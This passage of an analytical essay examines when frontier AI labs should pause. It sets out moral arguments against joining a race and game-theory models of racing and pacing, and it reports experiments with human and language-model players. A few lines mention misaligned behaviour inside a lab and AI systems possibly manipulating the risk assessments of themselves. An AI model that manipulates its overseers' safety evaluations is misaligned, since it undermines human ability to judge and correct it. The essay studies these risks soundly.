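A lab that has stopped once can point to that record, as well as its written policy, when it next promises to stop. Anthropic particularly needs such a record. Mowshowitz wrote in April that its dropped commitments had made later trust harder, both with Anthropic and between labs and governments. He puts more hope in a lab taking a stand now than in it promising to take one later. He has also promised to publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever pauses for an extended period at significant cost.

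How far a pause should change people's minds about a lab depends on how much the lab gives up by pausing. Suppose outsiders think there is a 20 percent chance that a lab would stop when it mattered. A lab that would stop takes a given opportunity to pause 80 percent of the time. A lab that wouldn't might pause for the publicity 40 percent of the time if it gave up little, but only 5 percent of the time if it gave up a lot. Outsiders should then raise their estimate from 20 to about 33 percent after a pause that sacrifices little, and to 80 percent after one that sacrifices a lot.

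By this standard OpenAI's two training halts are worth something, but not a great deal, because neither cost it its place among the leaders.

Keeping that place also gave other labs some evidence that a lab can survive a short pause. A bad outcome would have suggested the opposite. If the first lab to make a long pause collapses, executives elsewhere will cite it for years as a reason not to pause.

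A pause can also set an example for lawmakers. Karnofsky has found it much easier to get regulation that requires what developers already do than regulation that requires something new. He uses this to argue for modest, achievable commitments, but it also supports pausing, since governments could more easily require training halts if several labs had already managed them. He could fairly respond that, in his experience, officials also ask whether a practice slows the industry down, which a pause is meant to do.

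Such an example may spread without formal agreement. Grace lists valuable technologies, such as human cloning, that many countries have held back, often without explicit coordination. People can come to regard something as simply not done. Such a norm would be harder to establish for frontier AI, because some companies earn billions of dollars a quarter from it, as none ever did from cloning.

The main objection is that past restraint doesn't bind anyone. The AI Monitor's *The Voluntary Brake* argues of Anthropic's rewrite that supporters of a principle with no outside authority behind it have to win the argument again each time the pressure returns. That is true, and a precedent can't replace a regulator with the power to stop a training run. But it does change the argument inside the company. Staff who want to stop can point to the last pause, and managers can no longer say that stopping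 is impossible.

### Refusing to build it

In *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), the philosopher Bernard Williams describes George, a chemist with poor health, small children and no job. His wife has to work to support them, which strains the family. An older colleague offers to get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George objects to such weapons, but the colleague replies that the laboratory will carry on without him, and that the post would go to a man with no such scruples, who would probably push the research faster.

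If only the results count, George should obviously accept, since his family gains and the weapons research slows down. Williams objected that people are responsible for what they do themselves in a way they aren't for what others do, and that George can't treat his deepest convictions as just one more factor to weigh.

The colleague is making the replacement argument on a small scale. As in the case of a frontier lab, somebody else would fill the place and might behave worse, the person deciding stands to earn a good living by saying yes, and the people in danger have no say.

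But George would do less harm in the job because he would do it half-heartedly. A lab that stays at the frontier as the lesser evil has a weaker excuse, because it has to work at least as fast as the companies it fears. Its refusal would also change more, since a leading lab's departure might delay the frontier by two or three months, whereas the weapons laboratory could replace George at once. However, a lab's work is easier to defend than George's, because the same AI model that helps an attacker can also help a doctor, while the weapons laboratory exists to make weapons.

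A company has no conscience, so the closest match to George is an employee. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left Anthropic in September 2026 because he didn't want to contribute to what he saw as a race with OpenAI that was "gambling with our lives". Axios reported that his colleague Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, publicly agreed with him about the danger. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent, but said he believed Anthropic was trying its best. His job is to reduce the danger, so he can give a better reason for staying than George could for accepting his job.

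Jonathan Glover examined the excuse that someone else will do it anyway in "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975). He considers a scientist who develops chemical weapons and says, correctly, that someone else would do it if he didn't. Glover points out that a hired assassin could say the same, since somebody will always take the job. If the excuse works for the scientist, it is hard to find an act so bad that the excuse wouldn't cover it.

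Glover separately addresses the claim that one person's share of a harm is too small to matter. In his example, a hundred bandits come upon a hundred villagers, each with a bowl of a hundred beans. If every bandit takes one bean from every bowl, no villager can notice what any one bandit did, yet all the villagers go hungry. Glover concludes that tiny shares of harm have to count. This bears directly on marginal risk, where each lab can truthfully say that only a small part of a shared danger is its own.

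Glover was less sure about refusing to take part in wrongdoing whatever the consequences. Someone who refuses may avoid doing wrong themselves while other people are harmed as a result. If a careful lab's absence made a catastrophe more likely, the people at risk would have little reason to be grateful that it had stopped on principle.

Defenders of refusal can reply that the careful lab is guessing, and that every lab can make the same guess in its own favour. Under Alexander's fallback plan, the good companies would build dangerous AI first and use their lead to make it safe. Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, considers this basically the same as the openly domineering version favoured by some technology entrepreneurs, since both rest on the belief that "we are the good guys". Alexander has answered that he would rather not race. In a passage quoted by Pace (2026) in *Better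 Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, he says his first choice is a pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the companies most concerned about alignment.

A lack of consent doesn't settle whether a lab should stop. Drivers impose small risks on pedestrians who never agreed to them, and few people think driving is wrong. A lab that delays a useful medicine also affects people it hasn't asked. Frontier AI differs because some of its own developers describe a much larger danger. If five labs shared equally in a 10 percent risk of human extinction, each would be responsible for 2 percentage points. In a population of 8 billion, that is an expected 160 million deaths, a risk no government would knowingly accept when licensing a factory.

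Anyone who accepts this argument needs a different kind of pause from the one Irving proposes. In his proposal, the lab resumes training if no other lab stops, which makes sense if the pause was meant to send a signal or set an example. But if the lab stopped because it objects to putting people in grave danger without their agreement, a rival's refusal to stop is no reason to resume. The lab would have to wait until it could reduce the danger, or until the people it endangered had some real say in the decision.

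## Game-theory models of racing and pausing

Economists have built models to work out when a lab that cares only about profit would still slow down. Such a lab has to predict what its rivals will do, unlike one that refuses on principle to endanger people, so the models use game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. An equilibrium in these models is a set of strategies from which no player can gain by being the only one to switch. The models leave out nearly everything about real companies, so their numbers aren't forecasts, but they can show which facts a decision to pause depends on.

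### Why competition lowers safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams racing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. Its project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in a disaster that gives every team a payoff of 0. If the project succeeds, the winner gets 1 and each other team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams.

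Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by about ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. On the other hand, it already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and any such win is now riskier by ε. The two effects balance when

*s* = μ / (*e* × *n*)

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. With two bitter rivals (*e* = 1) and μ = 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half, so the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams it is 80 percent. If the two rivals mind losing only half as much, they choose complete safety.

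Making defeat less painful therefore makes the race safer. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) applies this idea to a pledge by every firm to donate much of any enormous profit it makes from AI. If the firms valued the donations as highly as the profits they kept, a pledge of half the profits would halve the effective enmity.

The model explains why a lab would cut corners, but it can't show when a pause would work, because each team chooses only once and can't see another team slow down and respond.

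### Two firms that can change speed

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-maximising firms that can change speed at any time, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). Safety, which includes alignment research and institutional preparedness, improves at a steady rate. There is no danger while the more capable firm stays at or below the level that safety can handle. Above that level, a disaster can happen at any time and permanently end both firms' profits.

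| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *a*ᵢ | Firm *i*'s speed, from 0 to 1 |
| *A*ᵢ | Firm *i*'s capability, which grows at speed *a*ᵢ |
| *A* | The capability frontier, meaning the higher of the two capabilities |
| *X* | The safety threshold, meaning the highest capability that is free of danger |
| *g* | The speed at which *X* rises, between 0 and 1 |
| *D* | *A* − *X*, the frontier's distance above safety |
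| *G* | The leader's capability minus the follower's |
| λ(*D*) | The hazard, or rate at which disaster arrives: zero at or below safety; above it, the hazard never falls as *D* grows |
| α | The rate at which a firm's profit grows with its own capability |
| β | The rate at which its profit shrinks with its rival's capability; smaller than α |
| *r* | The discount rate, or how fast future profits lose value for the firm |
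| λₑ | The effective hazard: the constant hazard that would make racing from the safety threshold worth the same as it is under λ(*D*) |

Until a disaster, firm *i* earns profits at the rate exp(α*A*ᵢ − β*A*ⱼ), where *j* is its rival. After a pause, a model above the safety threshold stays dangerous until safety catches up. This resembles what happens when a lab stops training but keeps its latest model in use.

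Fudenberg and Koh compare racing, in which both firms go at full speed forever, with pacing. In pacing, the follower races until it catches up with the leader, which adds no danger because danger depends only on the frontier. The leader advances to a chosen distance ahead of safety, then pauses until safety or the follower catches up. The best distance may be zero, in which case the leader pauses at once, or the leader may do best never to pause. It may also advance a little before pausing, because a longer lead brings extra profit while the follower catches up.

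Once the firms are level, they race if they are below the safety threshold and move along it at speed *g* when they reach it. If they are slightly above it, they pause. If they are far above it, they both race forever, because waiting for safety to catch up would mean too much lost growth and too much time in danger. Self-interested restraint therefore has to start early, because firms lose their reason to stop once capability is too far ahead of safety, even though the hazard is then at least as high as before.

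Which pattern can last depends on the effective hazard.

| Effective hazard λₑ | Which pattern is an equilibrium | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Only racing | Both firms earn more if they race together than if they pace together |
| Between the two cutoffs | Racing and pacing | Pacing together pays better, but slowing down against a rival that always races doesn't |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Only pacing | Slowing down for a while pays even against a rival that always races |

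A firm that races instead of pacing gains capability faster by 1 − *g*. If it races alone, its profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)α. If both firms race, each firm's progress reduces the other's profits, so their profits grow faster by only (1 − *g*)(α − β). Between the cutoffs, the danger outweighs the gain when both firms race but not the gain to a firm that races alone.

In that middle region, a lone pause fails even though both firms would like to slow down. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the leader is exactly on the safety threshold with a small lead, and its rival races whatever happens. Slowing down until the rival catches up is worth 0.3396 to the leader, in units of its current profit. Racing at once is worth 0.3448, about 1.5 percent more, so the leader races. If the rival were willing to pace after catching up, the same slowdown would lead to permanent safety.

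### A worked example with constant hazard

Suppose *r* = 0.5, α − β = 0.3 and *g* = 0.5, with time in years. The hazard is zero up to the safety threshold and a constant λ above it. Both firms start at the threshold.

If both pace, their profits grow at 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 a year with no danger. In multiples of current annual profit, this is worth

1 / (0.5 − 0.15) = 1 / 0.35 ≈ 2.86

If both race, their profits grow at 0.3 a year but a disaster may end them, so racing is worth

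1 / (0.5 − 0.3 + λ) = 1 / (0.2 + λ)

The firms are indifferent between racing and pacing at a hazard of 0.15, or about a 14 percent chance of disaster per year. They prefer racing at a hazard of 0.05, where it is worth 4, and pacing at 0.3, where racing is worth only 2.

This compares only joint outcomes. Whether one firm would break away depends on the equilibrium cutoffs. The lower cutoff, (1 − *g*)(α − β), is 0.15, the same as the crossover. The upper cutoff, (1 − *g*)α, depends on the value of α, not just on α − β. It is 0.25 if α is 0.5 and β is 0.2, and 0.45 if rivalry is stronger, with α at 0.9 and β at 0.6.

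| Hazard λ | Value of joint racing | Value of joint pacing | Equilibria if α = 0.5 | Equilibria if α = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4.00 | 2.86 | Racing | Racing |
| 0.20 | 2.50 | 2.86 | Both | Both |
| 0.30 | 2.00 | 2.86 | Pacing | Both |
| 0.50 | 1.43 | 2.86 | Pacing | Pacing |

At a hazard of 0.3, the fiercer rivals could end up racing even though each would be 43 percent better off if they both paced. If the hazard is constant, the leader's stopping rule is to pause either at once or never.

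If the firms race forever at the top row's hazard of 0.05, disaster is certain eventually and arrives after 20 years on average. The firms accept this because they are impatient and count only their own lost profits, so it should worry the public more than it worries them. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that cared about the wider damage would pace more readily.

Faster safety progress also reduces what firms lose by slowing down. If *g* rose from 0.5 to 0.8, the crossover would fall from 0.15 to 0.06, and firms would prefer joint pacing at a much lower level of danger. Fudenberg and Koh treat *g* as outside the firms' control, but labs do much of the safety research themselves, and both OpenAI and Anthropic shifted resources to it when they slowed down in 2026. Their model understates the value of a pause if pausing speeds up safety research, but overstates it if the best safety research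 needs ever more capable AI models.

### Hidden progress and distrust

So far, each firm can always see its rival's capability. Fudenberg and Koh also consider a lag, *L*, between building a model and deploying it, during which the rival can't see the new model. A firm that pretends to pace can then race in secret and build a lead of (1 − *g*) × *L* before its rival notices.

Pacing fails if the hazard is below the lower cutoff, however short the lag in detecting cheating, and can survive any lag if the hazard is above the upper cutoff. Between the cutoffs, with a constant hazard, it survives only if the lag is short enough. For the fiercer rivals in the example, Fudenberg and Koh's formula gives a maximum lag of about 20 months at a hazard of 0.3, six months at 0.2 and five weeks at 0.16, so firms have to be able to catch each other cheating faster when the hazard is smaller.

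Labs sometimes keep models hidden, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview for six weeks. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal hidden progress, for instance through an outside evaluator working inside the company.

However, this version of the model assumes that an AI system is dangerous only once it is deployed. That fits misuse by customers but not misaligned behaviour inside a lab, such as the breach at Hugging Face. If a hidden system can cause a disaster, racing in secret is less attractive, but the disaster may also happen before the rival notices anything.

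*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race between two firms that can't restart once they stop. If each firm immediately sees the other stop, neither will go past a certain point, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will follow. If each learns of the other's stop only after a long enough delay, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain.

Fudenberg and Koh then let each firm suspect that its rival is the kind that never stops, in a setting where each firm would always prefer to stop if the other did. When the firms have little trust that their rival is not this kind, every equilibrium still ends in disaster. With moderate trust, they may stop at once or race until disaster. With high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. Faster detection can do harm at moderate levels of trust, because it makes each firm more willing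 to wait for the other to stop first.

This gives a lab a self-interested reason to build a record of stopping, because rivals are then less likely to think it will race no matter what. Claims that a country or company "can't pause" have the opposite effect.

Armstrong and colleagues reached a less favourable view of transparency. In their example with two bitter rivals, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent if the teams learn either their own capabilities or everyone's. A leader that learns its rival is close has a reason to skimp on safety, and because each team chooses only once, the rival can't reward restraint. Real labs can respond to each other within hours or weeks, so the newer models probably describe them better. But the warning still applies to a lab that reveals how close it is to a breakthrough without showing that it has slowed down.

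### How much of the race is about the prize

A lab may hurry because it is impatient, because other labs bear part of the danger it creates, or because it wants to beat its rivals. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates the size of each effect in a model of three labs. Each lab uses 5 percent of its computing power for safety and chooses a constant share for capabilities research. The race runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

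A lab keeps slowing down as long as another month of delay reduces the hazard by at least a certain amount, which Gan calls the hurdle. For a racing lab the hurdle is

*N* × *r* + κ × (*N* − 1) × π

where

- *N* is the number of labs;
- *r* is the monthly discount rate;
- π is the share of the industry's total value that goes to the winner as a prize;
- κ measures how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds of winning it.

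With *N* = 3, *r* = 0.25 percent, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the hurdle is about 8.3 percent a month. Impatience accounts for 0.25 percentage points of this. The hazard externality adds another 0.5, because a lab's extra speed endangers the value of all three labs but the lab counts only its own loss. The contest for the prize accounts for the remaining 7.5. A common rule that set the same research share for every lab would lower the hurdle to 0.25 percent a month.

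| Situation | Computing power spent on research | Length of the race | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest, but no hazard externality | 3.1% | About 37 months | 33% |
| Hazard externality, but no contest | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

In Gan's model, removing the contest first closes 91 percent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule, but removing it after the hazard externality closes only 39 percent. The average is 65 percent. The order matters this much because the two causes multiply each other. A lab that ignores two-thirds of the danger has more reason to compete for any prize.

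These percentages also follow partly from the inputs Gan chose. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation, and then set κ so that racing labs would spend 50 percent on research. Gan therefore attributes to the contest whatever the other causes can't explain.

If racing carries a 25 percent chance of catastrophe instead, the contest's average share falls to 44 percent. If the chance is below about 12 percent, no value of κ fits, because impatience and the hazard externality alone would push the labs past 50 percent. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5 to 10 percent. Anyone who accepts those estimates can't use this model to attribute the race mainly to the prize.

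In Gan's model, if one lab alone cuts its research to the common rule's 0.06 percent of computing power, its rivals cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. That is 27 percent of the reduction the rule would achieve if it bound every lab.

An 18-point reduction by a single company would be enormous, though Gan presents it as a disappointing result. By a rough calculation, about 14 of those points come from the lab's own restraint and 4 from its rivals' response. But the lab's chance of winning the prize falls from a third to about 1 percent. With milder restraint, where the lab cuts its research to 10 percent, the chance of catastrophe falls to 68 percent and the lab keeps roughly a 19 percent chance of the prize.

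The benefit of one lab's restraint depends on how the labs' risks combine. Gan assumes that each lab contributes a third of the hazard, so one lab's restraint always removes some of it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, only the frontier is dangerous, so a lab behind the frontier that stops removes no immediate danger. Gan's assumption better fits the risk of accidents inside each company, while Fudenberg and Koh's better fits the risk from criminals who all want the most capable model.

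Rivals may not slow down when one lab does. Gan finds that when one of three labs slightly cuts its research, the others slow down if the prize is worth more than three times a lab's other value, and speed up if it is worth less. In the main example, the prize is worth exactly three times that value.

More safety work doesn't remove the incentive to hurry. In the model, if every lab had to spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety, racing labs would spend the other 75 percent on research, and the risk would fall only to 54 percent, compared with 4 percent under a common rule. This overstates the problem, because labs in the model earn nothing from customers during the race and so lose no income when they stop serving them. But the result still shows why audits that don't limit speed may lead labs to race faster with better precautions.

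Gan also finds that labs would slow to the pace of the common rule if they all published their capability findings immediately. No lab could get ahead, and each lab's research would advance every lab's frontier, so each would take the full danger into account. In practice, labs would withhold some findings or publish them late. Publishing would also help foreign rivals, and the model covers only the danger of AI escaping human control, not misuse of what the labs publish.

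### Two states and a moratorium

Governments face a similar decision. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states that each choose once between joining a moratorium and racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all economically relevant work. A state that races is more likely to win, but if it wins, it has a 15 percent chance of losing control of the AI, which harms both states.

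The result depends on four quantities. Δ is the leading state's advantage in capability, and σ is the uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence. *W*, between 0 and 1, is how much the loser suffers from a rival's safe win. *C* is the harm from losing control, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1.

Suppose *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1. Depending on Δ and *C*, the states end up in one of four situations, which Roussel and colleagues call worlds.

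| World | Stable outcome | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | Equal states, *C* below 1.6 |
| Trust | Both pause or both race, depending on what each expects | Equal states, *C* between 1.6 and 8.9 |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Equal states, *C* above 8.9 |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races | A large lead (Δ = 0.3), *C* below 3.9 |

The Trust world resembles the middle region in Fudenberg and Koh's model, since both sides want to pause but neither wants to pause alone. In the Subversion example, the laggard has about a 5 percent chance of winning if it pauses and 18 percent if it races against the paused leader, so it races despite the risk.

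A smaller prize makes pausing easier. If *W* falls to 0.7, equal states can sustain a moratorium when *C* is above 0.8 instead of 1.6. More uncertainty about the technology has a similar effect, because a state that isn't sure racing will work expects to gain less from it.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see *C* as high, citing expert warnings, opinion polls and the AI safety institutes that states have founded since 2023. These are good evidence of concern, but they don't show that leaders put the harm from a catastrophe at several times the value of winning. Two of the paper's seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

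The equations may also overstate the value of a moratorium. In them, when both states pause, one still eventually builds superintelligence, with no risk. A real moratorium could end before anyone learns to control such a system, or last so long that nobody gets the benefits.

### Races in the laboratory

People may not behave like the players in a model. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired people online and asked each to run a company in a technology race. Their main analysis covers 338 participants.

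In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved their company forward 1 step, or Unsafe, which moved it 1.5. Unsafe also earned 1.4 points more than Safe, whatever the opponent did. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player ahead at the end won 100 points. If the players were tied, they shared the points.

The winner could lose everything they had earned in the race. The probability of this was proportional to the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, up to 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

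Fernández Domingos and Han registered two hypotheses in advance, and the data supported neither. Players in the 90 percent group didn't choose Unsafe significantly less often than those in the 60 percent group. The risk players accepted in a separate test didn't predict their choices in the race.

In analyses that the researchers hadn't planned, players were more likely to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so. For a player who was level with the opponent and had just played Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had played Unsafe. This fits the idea that one lab's carelessness spreads to others.

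The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. Among players who had just seen both sides play Safe, those further behind were more likely to choose Unsafe, but the result was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Among players who had just played Unsafe themselves, those further behind were estimated to be slightly less likely to choose Unsafe again. The analysis also can't show that being behind caused these choices, because each choice depended on the whole history of the race.

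*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) repeated the two-player race with language models, playing each of seven models against itself. Fernández Domingos and Han also worked on this study. The table shows the share of Unsafe choices in the first five rounds.

| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
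| Humans | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73–83% |

Players with similar averages could still behave differently. The opponent's last move best predicted what humans and Claude Sonnet 5 did. The best predictor was the gap between the players for GPT-5-nano and the maximum risk for two Gemini models. Individual humans also differed from one another much more than repeated runs of most models did.

In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe in 20 percent of its decisions when it was leading and 33 percent when it was last. When one sentence in the prompt described its company's executive as a risk-taker, the pattern reversed, and it chose Unsafe in 63 percent of its decisions when leading and 50 percent when last.

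The models may not have understood the game, either. Pham and colleagues tested this on a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It correctly answered 97 percent of questions about the rules, but only 22 percent of those about how a move would change the state of the race and 17 percent of those about expected payoffs. Larger models may well do better, but a plausible series of moves doesn't prove that a model is reasoning strategically. These simulations are therefore poor evidence of how AI companies, or AI systems running them, would behave.

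### Where real labs differ from the models

Most of these models have two players, while the frontier has at least three leading labs and several close followers. Fudenberg and Koh argue in *Racing to Ruin* that firms won't go past a certain point. Their argument can extend to more firms, on the demanding condition that each one sees the others stop and trusts them to be rational. If a lab is 90 percent sure that each of four rivals would stop when stopping made sense, and judges them independently, it is only 66 percent sure that all four would. In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe also rises with the number of labs, from 53 percent with two to 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four.

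The players also agree on how dangerous the technology is, but real labs don't. Suppose that in the constant-hazard example one firm puts the hazard at 0.3 and the other at 0.05. The worried firm would pace if its rival did. The confident firm values racing at 4 and pacing at 2.86, and it can race whatever its rival does, so it would reject an offer of mutual restraint. As with the unilateralist's curse, the most optimistic lab has the most influence on the outcome. Persuading that lab that the danger is real could slow the race more than another promise from the worried one.

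A lab might struggle to show its progress even if it wanted to. Fudenberg and Koh represent capability as a single number that each firm can observe. But METR couldn't determine whether Anthropic had crossed its AI research threshold, even with the company's private figures. A rival would have found it even harder to tell from outside whether Anthropic was pacing or racing.

The most important assumption is that a disaster would hit every firm equally. Bova and colleagues point out that Armstrong's model depends on this, because every firm gets a payoff of zero after a disaster. The same assumption makes restraint profitable for the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model, since each survives only if both do.

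But the risk of a shared disaster doesn't always deter racing. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a model of the race to human-level AI, players race as if there were no risk, however large the catastrophe would be. This can happen when a player expects the disaster whether or not it races, because the size of the disaster then doesn't affect its choice. The follower in Fudenberg and Koh's model is in a similar position, because the leader alone determines the danger. Fear of a shared disaster therefore gives a lab more reason to stop when it is clearly ahead than when it is trying to catch up.

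Many real disasters would be much less evenly shared. The breach at Hugging Face, for instance, left OpenAI's rivals free to carry on. If accidents mostly hurt the lab that causes them, as in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, each lab has a reason to be careful but little reason to care whether its rival is. If they mostly hurt outsiders, even the reason to be careful disappears. A model that helped someone start an epidemic could kill many people without ending its maker's profits. A lab that cared only about profits would race at levels of danger well above the cutoffs in these models, unless the law made it pay for the harm.

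## When to stop and when to resume

A lab that is willing to pause alone still has to decide when to stop and what would let it resume. Both decisions depend on its lead, which determines how long it can pause before another lab matches its best model.

### Spending a lead

Suppose a lab is three months ahead of its nearest rival. If it stops and the rival keeps its pace, the rival catches up after three months. The lab can pause for those three months all at once, pause for six weeks now and six weeks next year, or work at half speed for six months. Each option uses up the whole lead, and any further pause puts the lab behind. It can regain a lead only by going faster than its rival later.

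*How to think about slowing AI* says it would be bad for a careful leading lab to slow down now by itself, because dangerous AI would arrive only slightly later and the lab would no longer be at the frontier when slowing down mattered more. *Slowing AI* calls that later period, shortly before AI becomes critically dangerous, "crunch time", and considers time then more valuable than time earlier.

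Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives a similar reason for having seen little value in the pause that campaigners proposed in 2023. The models of that time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone much, so using them to study alignment would have been like studying human psychology with bacteria. He thinks today's models are well worth studying, and that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. But no lab is known to be a year or two ahead of its closest rival, so a lab can't gain that much time by pausing on its own.

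Katja Grace argues for stopping as soon as possible. On her blog, worldspiritsockpuppet, she doubts that an early pause would use up a fixed supply of "pausing credit". She thinks one pause would make the next more likely, because people would have seen that it can happen and the machinery for it would exist. She also doubts that anyone can stop at exactly the right moment, because stopping takes time, nobody can tell how dangerous the newest models are, and by the time everyone is sure, it is late to begin. The machinery for pausing has wide support. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the lab employees' petition asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI down, in case that became necessary.

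These views conflict less than they seem to. Each stop may well build political support and practical skill for later ones, but it also uses up some of the lab's lead. *Slowing AI* makes the same distinction, arguing that policies that slow AI now would make similar policies more likely later, while a lab can use its lead only once. A lab could therefore practise early, with stops of a few days, and keep most of its lead for later.

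### Three months now or three months later

The drawback of waiting to pause is that better AI speeds up rivals as well as safety research. Suppose that by next year rivals progress *m* times as fast as today, and safety researchers work *k* times as fast. If the gap in capability hasn't changed, a rival that would need three months to close it today would need only 3/*m* months. In that time the lab can do 3 × *k*/*m* months' worth of safety work at today's pace, so waiting allows more safety work only if *k* is larger than *m*.

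| When the lab pauses (illustrative) | Length of the lead | Safety work done, at today's pace |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 3 months | 3 months |
| Later, with safety work 4 times as fast and rivals twice as fast | 1.5 months | 6 months |
| Later, with safety work twice as fast and rivals 4 times as fast | 3 weeks | 1.5 months |

The gap could also widen if the leader uses its own best model for research, or close if a follower copies its methods.

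There is some evidence for both numbers. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, which suggests an *m* of about 2 if rivals have sped up as much. For *k*, Anthropic described an experiment from April 2026 on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The experiment measured how much of the gap a method closed between the weak model's performance alone and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap in a week. A team of Claude agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000 in computing.

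But people had chosen that problem and its scoring, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models. *k* is probably high for well-defined experiments and close to 1 for hiring, legislation or trials on human volunteers. A lab would do best to start the slow work early and save its pause for experiments on the newest model. Some of Anthropic's work during its November delay could have started earlier. The Straits Times reported that the company found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and it didn't need a better model to begin that work.

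### Before training, before internal use or before release

In a paper on the timing of advanced AI, Bostrom finds that under many assumptions it is best to move quickly to human-level AI and then pause briefly before full deployment, which he summarizes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He adds that badly run pauses could do more harm than good. Pausing late lets the lab study the actual model, though the lab will already have built it.

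| Where the lab stops | Evidence it has | Danger already created | Cost already sunk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before a training run | Forecasts, small experiments, the previous model's behaviour | None from the new model | Planning and reserved chips |
| After training, before internal deployment | Tests of the finished model | Theft of the weights; misbehaviour during training and tests | Weeks or months of training on a huge number of chips |
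| Before release | Tests, plus records of how the model behaved at work | Theft; harm inside the lab; a successor built with the model's help | All of that, plus safeguards and launch preparations |

Money already spent shouldn't affect the decision, since the lab can't get it back, but what the money bought does matter. A lab that stops before training gives up a product that might have turned out badly, while one that stops before release gives up a product that works and that customers want. Just before release, the lab has the best evidence but is also most tempted to explain it away, so a lab that plans to decide late has good reason to fix its criteria early.

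If the lab mainly fears misuse by customers, it can wait to decide until just before release, when it knows the most about the model. If it fears theft or misaligned behaviour, it has to decide earlier, on weaker evidence. The breach at Hugging Face happened during testing, so even a hold on internal deployment would have come too late to prevent it.

In November 2026, Anthropic held back at all three stages at once by delaying training, release, and the full internal deployment of a frontier model.

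### Danger during the pause

A pause stops new abilities from appearing, but existing models stay as capable as they were. Customers still use them, and people keep finding ways around their filters and better tools for drawing out what they can do.

Fudenberg and Koh's model of racing firms shows why this leads to a long wait if a lab stops late. If the frontier is a distance *D* ahead of safety, and safety improves at a speed *g*, the wait lasts *D*/*g*. If safety improves half as fast as capability does at full speed, a lab that has gone one month of full-speed work too far has to wait two months, with some danger throughout. A three-month lead covers an overshoot of only six weeks. A lab that overshoots by more will lose its lead before its existing model is safe, unless it also restricts or withdraws the model.

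### Automated research as a stopping point

One natural place to stop is just before AI can do AI research by itself. After that point, rivals could close a gap in weeks, and the evidence about safety could become less reliable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) warns that AI systems might by then be doing much of the analysis behind a risk assessment and be able to manipulate it.

How close the labs are depends on the measure. Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, so a company that measured by code might have stopped by then. But Anthropic said that Claude still lagged well behind people in choosing goals. In one test, Anthropic deliberately picked 129 moments when a researcher had sent a session in an unhelpful direction, and asked models what they would have done next. Another Claude judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better than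 the human's choice 64 percent of the time, up from 51 percent for the best model five months earlier. Using only moments when the human had chosen badly favours the models.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* uses a broader measure and estimates that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. Dunya News' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) reports that AI collaborated on more than 90 percent of it. These are Anthropic's estimates of its own work, and another lab might count differently.

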